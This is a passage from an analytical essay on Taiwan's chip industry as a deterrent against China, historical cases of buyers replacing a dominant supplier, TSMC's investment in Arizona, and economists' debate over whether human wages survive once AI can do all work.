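| China | 17% | 9% |
| United States | 7% | 3% |
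| World | 10% | 5% |

A loss of 17% would make most leaders hesitate, but chips account for only part of it. In a war with the United States, China would lose much of its trade with rich countries even if Taiwan exported no chips. The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that the chips make using force more damaging to China, but not enough to outweigh its interest in eventual unification. It expects that China would almost certainly accept the damage and attack if Taiwan formally declared independence. The chips probably matter most when Chinese leaders are undecided and face no such political emergency.

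### Whether the United States would fight for chips

In November 2026 Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States needs Taiwan as an "indispensable" partner to win the AI competition with China. Voice of America's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026) quotes the State Department's response. The quoted statement praised Taiwan's economy and democracy and welcomed TSMC's investment in Arizona, but did not mention defending the island. American governments have generally been vague about whether they would defend Taiwan since their defence treaty with it ended at the start of 1980.

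AI has deepened American dependence on Taiwan. TSMC's plant in Arizona has begun making wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but the wafers have to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that assembles finished processors. David Feith, a former White House official, expects the United States to rely on Taiwan's hardware industry for many years (quoted in Fan, 2026, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). The Stimson Center argues that joint investment in AI could tie American interests more closely to Taiwan's security.

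The United States has also formed Pax Silica, a group of countries built around the chip supply chain. By November 2026 it had 25 signatories, but Taiwan, the most important producer, was only a "Non-Signatory Participant". American officials evidently want the chips, but this has not led them to make a formal commitment.

The analyst Lyle Goldstein argues in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026) that protecting chip plants in Taiwan cannot justify American intervention in a war with a nuclear-armed and highly motivated China. He welcomes TSMC's American factories but warns that they may come to seem like a "large bribe" to secure military protection.

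Goldstein is writing about what the United States should do, whereas the shield depends on what China expects it to do. The American debate can affect that expectation because Chinese leaders can follow it. They can also see that fighting for chips would stop production. Bloomberg estimates that the American economy would lose 3% of GDP in the first year of a blockade and 7% in a war. Going to war to break a blockade would therefore more than double the economic loss, before counting deaths. The economic case for intervention has to rest on later years, when China might otherwise control the plants or decide who may buy from them.

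American support for Taiwan, like China's claim to it, is older than the chip industry. President Truman sent the navy into the Taiwan Strait in 1950, and the United States and Taiwan signed a defence treaty in 1954. McKinney and Harris attribute American interest to Taiwan's democracy and to the position China would gain in East Asia if it took the island. If the United States fought, these would probably be bigger reasons than the supply of chips.

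An American government that cared only about the chips might also decide to destroy the plants instead of defending them. Tom's Hardware reported that Elbridge Colby, later the Pentagon's policy chief, said "destroying TSMC" was imperative if China tried to capture it, and that the job should not be left to Taiwan. British officials reasoned similarly about Sweden's iron mines in 1940.

Confidence in American rescue may have made Taiwan weaker. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours fewer American military commitments, says belief in the shield has likely contributed to Taiwan's low defence spending. By McKinney's figures, spending fell from more than 5% of GDP in the mid-1990s to less than 2%, where it stayed until the early 2020s. It would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, since Taiwan had just become a democracy and voters wanted money spent on other things, but it fell while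 China's armed forces were improving.

### How AI could make the plants a target

If AI determines which country becomes more powerful, China might attack Taiwan to cut off the United States' supply of chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) explain in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that export controls deny China the best AI chips, so it has less to lose if production stops, while American companies would lose their main advantage.

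Suppose that a halt in Taiwan's chip production would make the United States lose 5 units and China 4. If Chinese leaders count each unit of American loss as a gain of *w*, their net loss is 4 − 5*w*, and they would welcome the halt only if *w* were above 0.8. If export controls had already cut China's own loss to 1, they would welcome it once *w* passed 0.2. A government in an intense rivalry could easily value its rival's losses that much, although it would still have to weigh the losses from the war itself.

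Powers-Riggs and Bresnick did not expect the United States to achieve any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Once it did, an attack would do less to slow American AI, so Chinese leaders who wanted to slow it would have a reason to attack sooner. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has told the army to be ready to invade by 2027.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not predict an attack on these grounds. They expect politics to remain China's main consideration and note that Beijing may think American hopes for AI are exaggerated. Chinese AI companies were also only a few months behind their American rivals in 2025, despite having fewer chips. China would have a much stronger motive to attack if its leaders believed they were falling behind for good.

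### Why a conqueror could not run the plants

China would have another motive for invading if it could capture the plants and use them. Pham and Scholten argue that it could not operate captured plants, because they depend on foreign suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. ASML needs lasers and optics from the German companies TRUMPF and Zeiss, respectively. The software for designing chips comes mostly from American firms, and many of the specialized chemicals used in production come from Japan.

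TSMC's former chairman, Mark Liu, has said that "nobody can control TSMC by force". Pham and Scholten point out that a conqueror would get machines that need foreign parts and servicing. If TSMC could make everything itself, they say, invasion would look attractive, because China could seize the factories and take the lead in the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make other equipment that nobody can replace. If Washington barred them from helping, the captured plants could not maintain their tools, let alone keep up with competitors.

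Taiwan's chip industry is a nearly pure example of the cooperative asset described earlier, and the argument is convincing against the idea that China might invade to own the factories. The industry does less to deter a government that wants the island for other reasons or would be content to see production stop.

The threat to withhold supplies also loses force when the suppliers are already withholding them. Pham and Scholten criticize export controls for pushing China to replace foreign components whether or not it keeps the peace. In the bargaining model, too, sanctions that apply with or without an attack do not raise the attacker's cost of war. Pham and Scholten would therefore limit the controls to technology with direct military uses and state the conditions for lifting them. Analysts who expect an attack soon might prefer to keep China's technology as far behind as possible, and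 Pham and Scholten accept that their advice depends on the danger lasting many years rather than peaking soon.

China is trying to build its own chipmaking tools. In 2023 it produced a 7-nanometre chip without access to ASML's best machines. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have a working extreme ultraviolet machine before 2030, and it would then still need many of them running reliably. Each advance would make it easier for China to operate any plants it captured in Taiwan but would also reduce its need for them, so the net effect on its motive to seize them is uncertain. Each advance would also reduce China's fear of losing foreign supplies.

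China is also a supplier to the chip industry, with a near monopoly on gallium and germanium, two minerals used in chips. Its germanium exports to Taiwan fell to nothing between 2022 and 2024, according to the Stimson Center. After a conquest, foreign governments would be under pressure to compromise, because refusing to service Taiwan's chip plants would leave their own companies without most of the world's advanced chips for years. China could offer to keep exporting chips in return for spare parts, and some suppliers' governments might accept.

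If China took Taiwan without fighting, refusing to cooperate with it would be even harder, because the engineers might stay and foreign governments would have less reason to impose sanctions. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) examines whether China could gain control of the industry this way.

### Threatening to destroy the plants

McKinney and Harris wanted Taiwan to remove any doubt by threatening to destroy its chip plants itself. They took the name "Broken Nest" from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest. They thought an American promise to fight was losing credibility as China's army improved. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them the army aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond.

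The core of McKinney and Harris's proposal is a plan to destroy TSMC's facilities, perhaps through an automatic mechanism triggered once an invasion was confirmed. The United States and its allies would prepare to evacuate the engineers. Taiwan would also announce plans to hit chip factories on the mainland with missiles, and other countries would agree in advance to stop selling chips to China. To balance these threats with reassurance, Washington would state plainly that it does not support Taiwanese independence, so that China could hold back without feeling it had lost the island for good.

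Sweden's wartime threat to destroy its iron mines has been cited as a precedent, though the risk of losing the ore was probably not the main reason Germany did not invade.

Like any threat to destroy what an invader wants, a threat to destroy Taiwan's chip factories is hard to believe, because the government might hesitate once an invasion had begun. An automatic trigger would prevent that, but a false alarm could then wreck the economy in peacetime. The trigger would also need a definition of invasion. A landing on a small outlying island might be too low a threshold, but waiting until troops reached the factories might be too late.

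Remote disabling would avoid some of these problems. According to Pham and Scholten, ASML and TSMC have reportedly developed a way to shut down the most advanced lithography machines remotely after a hostile takeover. Someone outside the war zone could presumably give the order, and might be able to reverse it if Taiwan survived, so the threat is more credible than a threat of demolition. China would have to consider whether it could cut the machines off from outside signals before the order arrived, and it cannot test that before an invasion.

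The Council on Foreign Relations also objects that talk of destroying the industry Taiwanese people are proudest of would weaken their will to resist. Such talk would also help Chinese propaganda. In March 2023 China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, accused the United States of secretly preparing a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". Chinese state media have continued with a similar theme. *U.S. pressure threatens Taiwan's chip industry* (People's Daily Online, 2026), for example, is about the American demand for factories on US soil.

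The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that demolition could hurt Taiwan more than China. Taiwan's own forces would need advanced chips to build missiles during the war, and an embargo on chip sales to China would do China much of the same harm without destroying anything. McKinney and Harris answer that scorched earth would still be less terrible for Taiwanese people than a great-power war fought over and around their island. That comparison is fair only if the threat makes such a war less likely, which is disputed.

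The plan would also fail if China were willing to accept the loss. The Council thinks that any Chinese government that decided to invade would already have accepted it. McKinney and Harris concede that no single punishment on their list would be enough, but they hope that together the punishments would threaten goals that the Communist Party values as highly as Taiwan, such as economic growth and order at home.

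The case for deterring China by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants was stronger in 2021 than it is now. TSMC was then China's most important chip supplier, and losing it would have stopped Chinese high-tech industry in the middle of a war. Export controls have since cut off part of that supply, so China would now lose less. Destroying the plants would also take little from China if it could not run them after capturing them. And if China's aim were to stop chips from reaching American AI companies, destroying the plants would achieve it.

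### Why blockade is harder to deter

China could also try to force Taiwan to submit by cutting off its trade. In a CSIS survey of 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts, published in January 2024, about four-fifths of the Americans and three-fifths of the Taiwanese thought China could carry out a military blockade. Only about a quarter of the Americans and a sixth of the Taiwanese thought it could carry out an invasion. The difference is large in both groups, though the fractions are rough because the samples were small.

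China could blockade Taiwan without needing to operate its chip factories, so the prospect of ASML refusing to service them for a conqueror would not deter a blockade. A threat by Taiwan to demolish the plants would also be much less believable in a blockade than in an invasion, because Taiwan would be destroying an industry that it still controlled and might soon be able to use again.

Stopping Taiwan's chip production would take little effort, because the island imports nearly all its fuel and the plants use a great deal of electricity. When CSIS ran 26 war games of a blockade in 2025, it calculated that Taiwan's natural gas would last about ten days without new deliveries. Coal and oil would last longer, but the government would have to choose between powering factories and homes.

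Bloomberg estimates that a blockade would cost China about 9% of GDP in a year, roughly half as much as a war. China could limit the damage by inspecting ships instead of stopping all of them, and could call off the operation if the costs grew too high. It could even let chip exports through while blocking other goods, which would give the countries that buy the chips less reason to intervene. Their navies might have to fire first to break the blockade.

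Pham and Scholten think their argument still has some force here, because China would need foreign machines and software even during a blockade, and the supplier countries could threaten to withhold them. They admit that supply chains deter full-scale war better than they deter lesser measures, and that the threat works only if governments say beforehand which actions would trigger it. That would be difficult to decide, because an inspection regime could begin with a few ships and tighten over months.

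The US government has briefed executives from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm on the danger, Taiwan News reports. Companies running out of chips would want the crisis to end quickly. Some might ask their governments to send warships, but others would find it easier to press Taiwan to accept China's terms.

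## How buyers end their dependence on a supplier

A company that fears losing Taiwan's chips can pay someone to make them elsewhere. This is a form of substitution, which means replacing a supplier by stockpiling, finding new sources, inventing an alternative or producing at home. Substitution usually costs more than staying with the current supplier, so how much a buyer will pay for it depends on how much the buyer fears an interruption.

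Suppose a country would lose 100 for each year it went without some import, and making the product at home would cost 6 a year more than importing it. If the country sees a 2% chance each year of losing the import, home production saves it an average of 2 a year, less than the extra 6 it costs. If the supplier threatens an embargo and the chance rises to 10%, home production saves an average of 10 a year and is worth the extra cost. Even without a threat, when the chance stays at 2%, home production becomes worthwhile once a year without the import would cost the country more than 300. A supplier that becomes more indispensable therefore gives its customers a stronger reason to replace it, even if it has always been reliable.

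A buyer can reduce a supplier's leverage by replacing only the supplies it needs most urgently. If the most urgent tenth of its uses accounts for half of the potential loss, a plant that covers that tenth halves the supplier's leverage, even though the supplier keeps 90% of its sales.

Private companies tend to spend too little on safe sources of supply, because a firm that pays extra for one can lose business to competitors that don't. Large substitutions have therefore often required government funding or the pressure of war.

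### Southern cotton

In 1861 the Confederacy, the slave-holding states that had left the United States, expected Britain to enter the American Civil War on the Southern side because of cotton. The South grew about three-quarters of the world's cotton, according to an essay by Meng Kit Tang in Ketagalan Media. The Confederate government never passed an embargo law, but planters, merchants and local committees kept most of the 1861 crop at home.

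The Confederacy withheld its cotton at a bad time. British mills had large stocks after a record American harvest, and the Union navy's blockade was still weak enough that the Confederacy could have sold cotton and bought weapons. By the time the stocks ran low, the blockade stopped most exports. British cotton imports changed as follows, in millions of pounds by weight.

| Year | From the United States | From elsewhere | Total |
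|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 1,116 | 275 | 1,391 |
| 1862 | 14 | 510 | 524 |
| 1864 | 14 | 879 | 893 |
| 1866 | 520 | 857 | 1,377 |

Most of the replacement cotton came from India and Egypt. By 1864, other countries had made up about 55% of the lost American supply. Britain spent about £78 million on cotton that year, up from £36 million in 1860, but got 36% less of it. Much of the hardship fell on unemployed mill workers. At the end of 1862, nearly half a million people in the cotton districts were living on relief.

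Substitution only partly explains why Britain stayed out of the American Civil War. In the autumn of 1862, when the shortage was near its worst, the cabinet considered offering to mediate but decided against it. Ministers feared a war with the United States, and Tang adds that President Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation made it harder to support the South. New sources mattered more afterwards, by easing pressure on the government to reconsider.

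American growers recovered most of the British market by 1880. That was no help to the Confederacy, which had collapsed in 1865.

### Chilean nitrate

Chile lost its market for sodium nitrate without threatening anyone. Nitrate from the Atacama Desert was the main traded source of nitrogen for fertilizer and explosives. Chile had taken the richest deposits from Peru and Bolivia in a war that began in 1879, and a tax on nitrate exports then provided about half of government revenue. In 1913 Chile still supplied more than half of the world's commercial nitrogen.

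Buyers of Chilean nitrate worried about running out. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes urged scientists to make fertilizer from nitrogen in the air. The German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated a way to turn that nitrogen into ammonia in 1909, and the company BASF opened the first full-scale plant in 1913. A year later, the British blockade cut Germany off from Chile's nitrate.

Germany had been importing roughly 800,000 tonnes of nitrate a year, containing about 125,000 tonnes of nitrogen. By 1918 BASF's two plants were making about 100,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year. Replacing most of the Chilean supply therefore took nine years from the laboratory demonstration, or four from the start of the blockade. The wartime shortage mainly affected food production because explosives had priority. Farms received about half as much nitrogen as before the war, and harvests fell.

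Chile's exports recovered in the 1920s, but other countries were adopting the German process for making ammonia. By the mid-1930s Chile supplied less than a tenth of the world's nitrogen. Buyers worldwide had taken about 20 years to switch, and by then ammonia was cheaper than nitrate.

### Synthetic rubber

When Japan conquered Malaya and the Dutch East Indies in early 1942, the United States lost the source of more than 90% of its rubber. It had used about 775,000 tons in 1941, and its stockpile would have lasted less than a year at that rate.

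American factories made about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941 and about 760,000 tons in 1944. In under three years, synthetic rubber had replaced nearly all of the country's pre-war rubber consumption. The government spent about $700 million, or 0.4% of one year's GDP, on 51 plants. Drivers also faced nationwide petrol rationing and a speed limit of 35 miles per hour, mainly to save tyres.

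The Americans could move this fast because German chemists had developed the main type of synthetic rubber around 1930, and American companies already knew how to make it. They had not built large plants because natural rubber was cheap.

American companies had responded on a smaller scale to an earlier rubber scare. From 1922 Britain restricted rubber exports from its Asian colonies, and the price rose from under 20 cents a pound to more than a dollar in 1925. The companies recycled more old rubber and started plantations in Liberia and Brazil. Natural rubber sold well again after 1945, but it never regained the whole market.

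Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe in 2022, and its share of the European Union's gas imports fell from about 45% in 2021 to about 19% in 2024. Tang compares this with the cotton embargo and concludes that leverage weakens when it makes customers adapt.

### American pressure to move chip production

The US government fears that China could cut off the supply of Taiwan's chips, though Taiwan itself has not threatened to withhold them. In late September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the television channel NewsNation that he wanted Taiwan and the United States each to make half of the chips for the American market. He argued that the United States could not protect Taiwan if it depended on Taiwan for the chips needed to protect it. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied within days that Taiwan would not agree to an even split. John Cheng, a retired businessman writing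 in the Taipei Times, thought that moving half of production would take about ten years even with a serious effort.

The United States and Taiwan signed a trade agreement in January 2026 through the offices that serve as their unofficial embassies (Site Selection, *Investor Watch*, 2026). According to the Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona*, Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion directly in the United States after the White House pressured them with tariffs. Taiwan also pledged at least $250 billion in credit guarantees. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) calls these guarantees "additional Taiwan investment", but a guarantor promises to repay a lender only if the borrower fails to, so Taiwan has not agreed to spend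 that money.

TSMC had been expanding its American plans since 2020. Its total commitment has grown more than twentyfold.

| Date of announcement | Total planned investment in the United States |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion |
| December 2022 | $40 billion |
| April 2024 | $65 billion |
| March 2025 | $165 billion |
| July 2026 | $265 billion |

The first three figures are from Global Construction Review's *TSMC commits 100bn more to make advanced chips in Arizona*, and TSMC (2022) confirms the second. The March 2025 total is from the White House's *Another Historic Investment Secured Under President Trump* (2025). TSMC and the U.S. Department of Commerce give the latest total as $265 billion.

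President Trump put TSMC's total US investment at $365 billion at a ceremony in Phoenix on 4 December 2026, after the company's chairman, C. C. Wei, spoke of investing another $100 billion. TSMC then told Reuters that Wei had already announced the $100 billion in July and that the total was still $265 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资* (2026). A White House official nevertheless repeated the $365 billion figure.

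The $265 billion has no fixed timetable. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the schedule for the latest $100 billion would depend on the market. TSMC planned to invest $60–64 billion worldwide in 2026. If it kept spending at that rate and put a third into Arizona, the programme would take about 13 years. TSMC expects its annual spending to rise, which would shorten that time.

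TSMC's first Arizona plant has been producing 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. In 2022 the company expected the second to start making 3-nanometre chips in 2026, but EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) now gives the expected start as 2027.

### What the insurance costs

TSMC expects its foreign plants to lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 3 to 4 percentage points in the later stages of their expansion. That is roughly $5–6 billion a year, based on annualized revenue of about $160 billion in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC can absorb this cost or pass some of it on to customers.

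Bloomberg estimates that a blockade of Taiwan would cost the United States 3% of GDP in the first year, or roughly $900 billion. If the foreign plants could halve that loss, spending $6 billion a year on them would be worthwhile as long as the annual chance of a blockade was above about 1.3%. The true threshold is probably higher, because some of the loss would come from broken trade links and financial panic, which factories in Arizona could not prevent. Even so, the size of the potential loss helps explain why Washington wants the plants.

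### What Taiwan plans to keep

Taiwan's government accepts the investment but wants to limit how much of the industry moves. After the July announcement, its cabinet said Taiwan would keep the largest production capacity, the most advanced technology and the most complete supplier network, according to 中央社's *台積電投資美國再擴大* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reported the same policy on technology.

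TSMC's plans mostly fit this policy. It is building 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, while the Commerce Department counts 12 in the whole American programme. Taiwan began making 3-nanometre chips at the end of 2022, more than four years before Arizona is due to. The gap could narrow, because TSMC now says it will also make chips in Arizona with A14, its next major technology (愛傳媒, *魏哲家笑稱每次見川普都要增加1千億美元投資 川普順勢稱台積電要投資3650億美元*, 2026). It plans to start volume production of A14 in 2028 but has not said when production will begin in Arizona.

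In October 2026 Trump said the United States would soon have half of the world's chip capacity. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said he did not know how Trump had calculated this, and forecast that Taiwan would still have a 70–80% share in 2035. *嫌台湾太远，美军方砸钱推芯片回流* (程, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports the exchange, drawing on Taiwanese newspapers. It does not specify which chips Kung meant, but he presumably meant the most advanced ones, because Taiwan makes far less than 70% of all chips.

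On that reading, Kung expects Taiwan's share to fall from about 90% today to about 70–80%. The Heritage Foundation cites an industry estimate that investment could give the United States at least 28% of advanced capacity. If both forecasts used the same definition of "advanced", Taiwan could have at most 72%, near the bottom of Kung's range, and less after subtracting South Korea's and Japan's shares. But the industry usually defines "advanced" more broadly, and by that definition Taiwan's share was already only 69% in 2022.

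### Whether factories abroad weaken or strengthen the tie

Chip factories in Arizona might weaken the American reason to defend Taiwan. With chips made at home for its armed forces and most important companies, the United States would lose less if Taiwan fell. Tseng Hsien-ying, a Taipei city councillor and former TSMC engineer quoted in the Global Times, fears that moving money, staff, technology and orders abroad could weaken the silicon shield within two to five years. The Global Times has an interest in publicizing such fears, since China benefits if Taiwanese people doubt American support.

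The opposite view is that the factories bind the two countries together. Raymond Greene, the senior American representative in Taipei, described the July investment as a sign of confidence in their relationship, according to Focus Taiwan's *AIT welcomes TSMC's additional US$100 billion U.S. investment pledge* (2026). Taiwan's cabinet said investment in the United States would strengthen the strategic position of Taiwanese industry. If the Arizona plants depend on research, engineers and parts from Taiwan, a Chinese attack would threaten American factories and jobs as well as imports. The United States could also fight for longer if it made some of its own chips, as Lutnick's argument implies.

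Chile had no stake in the German ammonia plants that replaced its nitrate, whereas TSMC owns its chip plants in Arizona. Ownership lets the Taiwanese company keep the profits and much of the knowledge. It does not by itself protect Taiwan, because the US government could keep the plants running under other management if China took the island.

The best test of whether TSMC's Arizona plants reduce American dependence on Taiwan is how long they could maintain their output if a blockade cut them off from the island. If they would fail within weeks, they give the United States another reason to prevent a blockade, but if they could run for years, they mostly help it live with one. How long they could run may change around 2029, when TSMC is due to open an advanced packaging plant in Arizona. Until then, many of the finished wafers have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

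If the Arizona factories weaken the tie between the United States and Taiwan, American support through arms sales, military planning and public warnings to China would be expected to decline as the factories' output grows. Washington should be willing to offer firmer commitments in return for the factories if they strengthen the tie, but the Commerce Department's summary of the January agreement mentions no such commitment. Steady support would be harder to interpret, since the United States also has reasons to defend Taiwan that have nothing to do with chips.

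### What slows substitution

Copying chip production is much harder for buyers than planting cotton in Egypt was. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and a small error in any of them can ruin it. Engineers learn to reduce these errors through practice, and they cannot fully write down much of what they learn. TSMC had to bring hundreds of experienced workers from Taiwan to help set up its first Arizona plant. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* reports that the plant took nearly five years, compared with about two in Taiwan, partly because of labour problems and rising costs. The five years seem to run from the announcement in May 2020, since construction began in 2021, but the plant was still slow by Taiwanese standards.

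Tacit skill can move when people do. One of TSMC's senior vice-presidents, Lo Wei-jen, left for its American competitor Intel, the Global Times notes.

Chip plants also need many suppliers nearby. In Taiwan, firms that provide chemicals, spare parts and repairs have grown up around TSMC, so a plant can often fix a problem without waiting for a delivery from overseas. A single factory abroad does not provide enough business to attract all of them. The second $250 billion in the January agreement is therefore meant to help other parts of the supply chain move to the United States.

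A supplier's continual improvement may be the biggest obstacle for a competitor. TSMC says that developing a new technology, building the capacity and reaching high-volume production now takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts". TSMC has an interest in discouraging competitors, but its own record supports the estimate. It has introduced a major new generation about every three years, so a newcomer that started work today on matching its 2-nanometre chips would probably finish about two generations behind. Chile had no such advantage, because its nitrate did not improve between 1910 and 1930.

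Being two generations behind matters less for weapons than for AI. Many weapons run on older chips, so a buyer could secure supplies for its armed forces long before it caught up in AI. The leading chipmaker can also fall behind, as Intel did. It made the world's most advanced chips until the late 2010s, when years of delay with its 10-nanometre technology let TSMC overtake it.

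## Economic arguments about whether AI powers would trade with humans

Britain found other sources of cotton, and Germany learned to make its own nitrate. If AI systems learn to do everything that people can do, they could become a substitute for human workers too. Most of humanity would then be in a weaker position than AI powers, meaning AI systems that act for their own ends, or states and companies whose strength rests on AI instead of human labour.

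Some economists think people would still have plenty to sell because of comparative advantage, which is the ability to make something while giving up less of other goods than a trading partner would. People can have this advantage even when the partner is better at making everything.

### Why trade can pay when one side is better at everything

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains the idea with hamburgers and cat videos.

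| | Energy per hamburger | Energy per cat video | Hamburgers forgone per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules | 1 |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules | 4 |

The AI uses far less energy to make either good. But it gives up four hamburgers for every video it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the person trades the AI a video for two hamburgers, the person uses 10,000 joules to get hamburgers that would have taken 20,000 to make. The AI uses 10 joules to get a video that would have taken it 20. Any exchange rate between one and four hamburgers per video leaves both better off.

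The AI saves only 10 joules on this trade, so it would not trade if agreeing on the price and checking the video used more energy than that. Steve Newman's *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* applies this objection to real work, arguing that an AI could often finish a job faster than it could explain the job to a person.

The example also assumes the person starts with a supply of energy. A person who had to buy energy from the AI could not get enough to make any cat videos, despite still having a comparative advantage in them. The person needs 10,000 joules to make a video, but the AI would trade at most four hamburgers for it, which take the AI a total of 20 joules to make.

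### Whether scarce computing power would keep wages high

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid work because computing power will always be limited. He accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task. But using AI for one task takes computing power away from another, while human work uses none.

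In Smith's example, the same computing power can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it as one would give up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine. The human therefore keeps the job, and patients in a society made very rich by AI might pay a great deal for the appointment.

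Critics often reply that computing power will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that it would matter however abundant computing power became, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI, so diverting it to medicine would mean giving up more and more value.

Smith is right that computing power will never be unlimited, but the doctor's pay depends on the price of computing power. Suppose the supply grew until the most valuable engineering was done and the same amount of computing power cost $50. An AI appointment would also cost $50. A human appointment, which is a fifth as good, would be worth about $10.

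Smith worries most that AI will compete with people for energy and land. Horses lost their place partly because the land under city stables became more valuable for other things. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not certain, and he favoured limits on data centres so that AI never takes too much of the energy and land people need. He also thinks other bottlenecks may hold AI back first, such as the cost of a chip factory, which has tended to double every four years. Newman replies that if people need governments to protect their share of energy and land, they are relying on politics rather than comparative advantage.

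In *What About The Horses?* (2025), the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok defends Smith's conclusion by arguing that people would do better than horses did. He writes that engines were better than horses by about the same factor at everything horses did, whereas AI's lead over people varies from task to task. The more AI there is, the more people can concentrate on the tasks where its lead is smallest. He adds that people can use new technology to produce more, as a farmer does with a tractor, and that as long as people own the AI systems, they will spend much of the income on things that other people provide, such as healthcare and restaurant service.

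Tabarrok concedes that people could produce more and still earn less, if the price of what they make fell faster than their output rose. Cheap copies of AI workers could have this effect. In the LessWrong discussion of *What About The Horses?*, one commenter imagines an AI that runs on 10 watts and is twice as good as the best economists and a thousand times as good as the best programmers. People's comparative advantage would be in economics, but a human economist would do only half as much as the AI. An employer could therefore get the same work from the AI for 5 watts, while the human needs about 100 watts to stay alive.

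That calculation assumes that employers can run as many copies as they like for little more than the price of electricity. If chips were scarce, an AI worker would cost much more than its electricity, and a human could charge more too. Another commenter points out that raising and training a human worker takes about 20 years, while starting another copy of an AI takes about 20 minutes. But each copy needs a chip, so Smith's argument depends on how quickly the world can build chips and power stations.

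### How wages could fall below subsistence

Comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade but not a wage that someone can live on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, uses a standard model of production to show how wages could fall that far. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace human workers in every task. Output *Y* depends on technology *A*, labour *L*, capital *K* (such as factories and roads) and land *W*:

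*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ

The exponents are positive and add up to one, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. Markets are competitive, so a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. An AGI adds to labour exactly as another person would. The amount of land is fixed.

Suppose for illustration that the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, and that AGI multiplies the labour supply by 1,000. The table shows how the wage changes, measured first in goods and then in the amount of land a day's pay would rent.

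| What grows | Wage in goods | Wage in land |
|---|---|---|
| Labour 1,000-fold | 6% of its old level | 0.1% |
| Labour and capital 1,000-fold | 50% | 0.1% |
| Labour and capital 1,000-fold, and technology doubles | 100% | 0.1% |

The first row shows the short-run danger, in which AI workers multiply faster than anyone can build factories and railways for them. Once capital catches up, the wage recovers to half its old level, and if technology also doubles, it recovers completely. On these figures, fairly ordinary technological progress would protect the wage, measured in goods.

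The amount of land a worker's wage can rent does not recover, because rents rise along with output. Growing food takes land, so workers could afford enough food only if farms could grow it on far less land than they do now. Barnett describes a similar outcome in which AGIs bid up the price of land until people cannot earn enough to eat.

Before the Industrial Revolution, when wages fell below subsistence, people died and the shortage of workers pushed wages up again. AGIs could remove this floor on wages. If an AGI costs less to maintain than a person, AGIs could keep working and multiplying at a wage on which people would starve.

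Barnett thinks technology may raise wages for many years after AGI arrives, but not forever, because physics limits how productive anything can become. He guesses there is about a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and about a two-in-three chance within 100. He did not derive these odds from the model.

Tabarrok objects mainly that this model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. Economists find that even people with and without college degrees are imperfect substitutes for each other. If AI is also an imperfect substitute, wages should hold up better than in the table. But the 10-watt AI was an imperfect substitute too, and the humans competing with it still could not earn a living.

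Barnett notes that low wages need not mean poverty, because people could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. They could also live on rent. In the last row of the table, the rent on a plot of land rises about a thousandfold, so a family that owned a farm would become rich even if nobody wanted to hire them.

### Restrepo's model of wages and labour's share

The economist Pascual Restrepo is more optimistic about wages but expects human work to become a negligible part of the economy. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work using a finite amount of computing power for each, and that the world's computing power will grow without limit.

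The model divides work into bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy and advancing science are likely bottlenecks, while live performance and hospitality may be supplementary. A fixed number of people cannot supply ever more bottleneck work, so AI eventually does it too, though some people may keep working alongside it. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

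Restrepo argues that comparative advantage does not reserve any of the bottlenecks for people, because a large enough trading partner makes both goods for itself and sets the price. In the hamburger example, a very large AI economy would both make and buy cat videos, and would pay the person four hamburgers per video.

If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

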